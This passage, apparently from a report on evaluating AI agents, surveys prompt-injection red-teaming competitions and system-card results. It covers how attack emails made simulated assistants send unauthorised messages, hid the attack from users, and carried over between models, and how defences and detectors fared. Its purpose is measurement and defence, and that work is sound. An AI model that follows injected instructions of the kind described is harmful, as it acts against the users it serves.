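Public competitions are another way to bring in skilled attackers. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe one in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The security company Gray Swan has run a series of others, including one in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and one in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

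| | LLMail-Inject | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Targets | Two models, with added defences | 22 models | 13 models |
| Prizes | Cash, more for early and difficult solutions | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What participants saw | Which stages each attempt passed | The agent's responses | The earlier conversation and the agent's responses |

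#### LLMail-Inject

Participants had to write an email that got past the defences and made the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. They knew which defences they faced and roughly how these worked, but not the exact instructions given to the assistant. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded.

The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks and reopened the competition. Unlike a single round, this gave both sides a chance to respond. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o mini when it had all the defences together. But the organisers had changed so many things at once that they couldn't tell which change had helped.

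Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that success rates in competitions depend on where teams choose to practise, because a team may make hundreds of attempts on one level and then reuse the solution on another. They therefore calculated what share of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it. When the attack had to make GPT-4o mini send a figure from another email, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined.

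Teams that succeeded in the first phase made an average of 89 failed attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. The number of failed attempts also varied widely between teams. For the classifier, the standard deviation was nearly five times the average, so a typical successful team probably made far fewer.

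Participants faced no penalty for failed attempts, and they learned whether the defences had caught each email. Someone attacking a stranger's assistant would usually get no such feedback. The competition also had essentially one goal, sending an unauthorised email, so its results are less informative about agents that write code or make payments.

The organisers later replayed the attacks on models that had not taken part. Meta SecAlign sent an unauthorised email in 32% of cases and GPT-5 in 22.8%, although GPT-5's rate on several earlier agent benchmarks had been at most 0.2%. Varied attacks by people are evidently a harder test than a few templates. But these attacks are now public, so developers can train on them, as they can with any fixed test set.

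#### The Gray Swan competitions

In the spring 2025 competition, participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had specified. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks this rose to nearly 100% for most models. The organisers planned to keep the resulting leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to it.

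When a model enters can also affect its result. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks to learn what worked on the other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

The late-2025 competition also required that the agent's final reply give its user no sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues report that success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the lower rate, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

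Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants saw more of the conversation than a real attacker would. But a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often, since the rates average attempts by beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes.

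Many of the stored attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model they had fooled. Their strength also depended on which model they had originally beaten. The 44 stored attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set gathered mainly from weak models will therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

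This is worse for outsiders because the organisers, concerned about misuse, published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen and chosen because they had failed on every closed model. The organisers evaluate models on the full set by request, and gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. A laboratory that trains on those attacks should do better when they are replayed, whether or not its models have become better at resisting new ones.

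Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But their own attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a low success rate for carried-over attacks guarantees little.

Gray Swan has responded by repeating the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. Participants in that contest attack the product that customers use, which removes one important difference between the test and deployment.

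### Success after one attempt and after many

AI companies now publish some results of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The attacker is usually a program run by the company or a contractor. Dziemian and colleagues mention one called Shade, built by Gray Swan, which companies have used to evaluate leading models. It doesn't need a prize as an incentive, and it can make hundreds of attempts without having an account shut down.

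Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives separate results for different numbers of attempts. As VentureBeat reports, attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its screen had these success rates:

| Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In a restricted coding environment, the attacks failed all 200 times. A single figure for the model would have hidden both differences.

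If every attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, about eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In about a fifth of them, all 200 attempts failed.

The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The meaning of these figures depends on whether they count scenarios or attempts. If attacks succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, Fable 5 was very hard to attack. But an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time if 0.41% of attempts succeeded and all had the same chance.

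When a company reports many tests, the results can be interpreted in different ways, and the same card is an example. Anthropic describes the closely related Claude Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models, and says it had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula used the card to reach a less favorable conclusion in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They conclude that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the headline was too reassuring.

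Later cards report further progress. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. The company ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect the model better than the product.

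In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues published the most recent figures by number of attempts, for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the tasks, attackers and definition of success all differ.

### Combining repeatable and realistic tests

Stored attacks are useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness, since the attacks stay the same while the model changes. They can also rule out a defence. If it fails against attacks that anyone can copy, there is no need to hire experts to test it further. A good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one, especially if the developer had access to the attacks.

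Adaptive tests have a similar asymmetry. Nasr and colleagues write that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. That failure is informative only if readers know who tried, for how long and with what access. A competition can attract more skilled attackers than most laboratories can hire, but participants choose their own targets, and both the people and the scenarios change between rounds. A lower success rate in a later round could result from better models, harder scenarios or less interested attackers. The rate also doesn't measure how often attacks happen outside the competition.

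Storing the attacks afterwards can answer some questions that the competition leaves open. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases of LLMail-Inject, counting only emails that had made the assistant send the message. Because the detectors didn't change, any difference had to come from the attacks:

| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
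|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues take the classifier's decline as a sign that the attacks had become harder. They were harder for the classifier to detect, but TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads an email, caught more of them than before.
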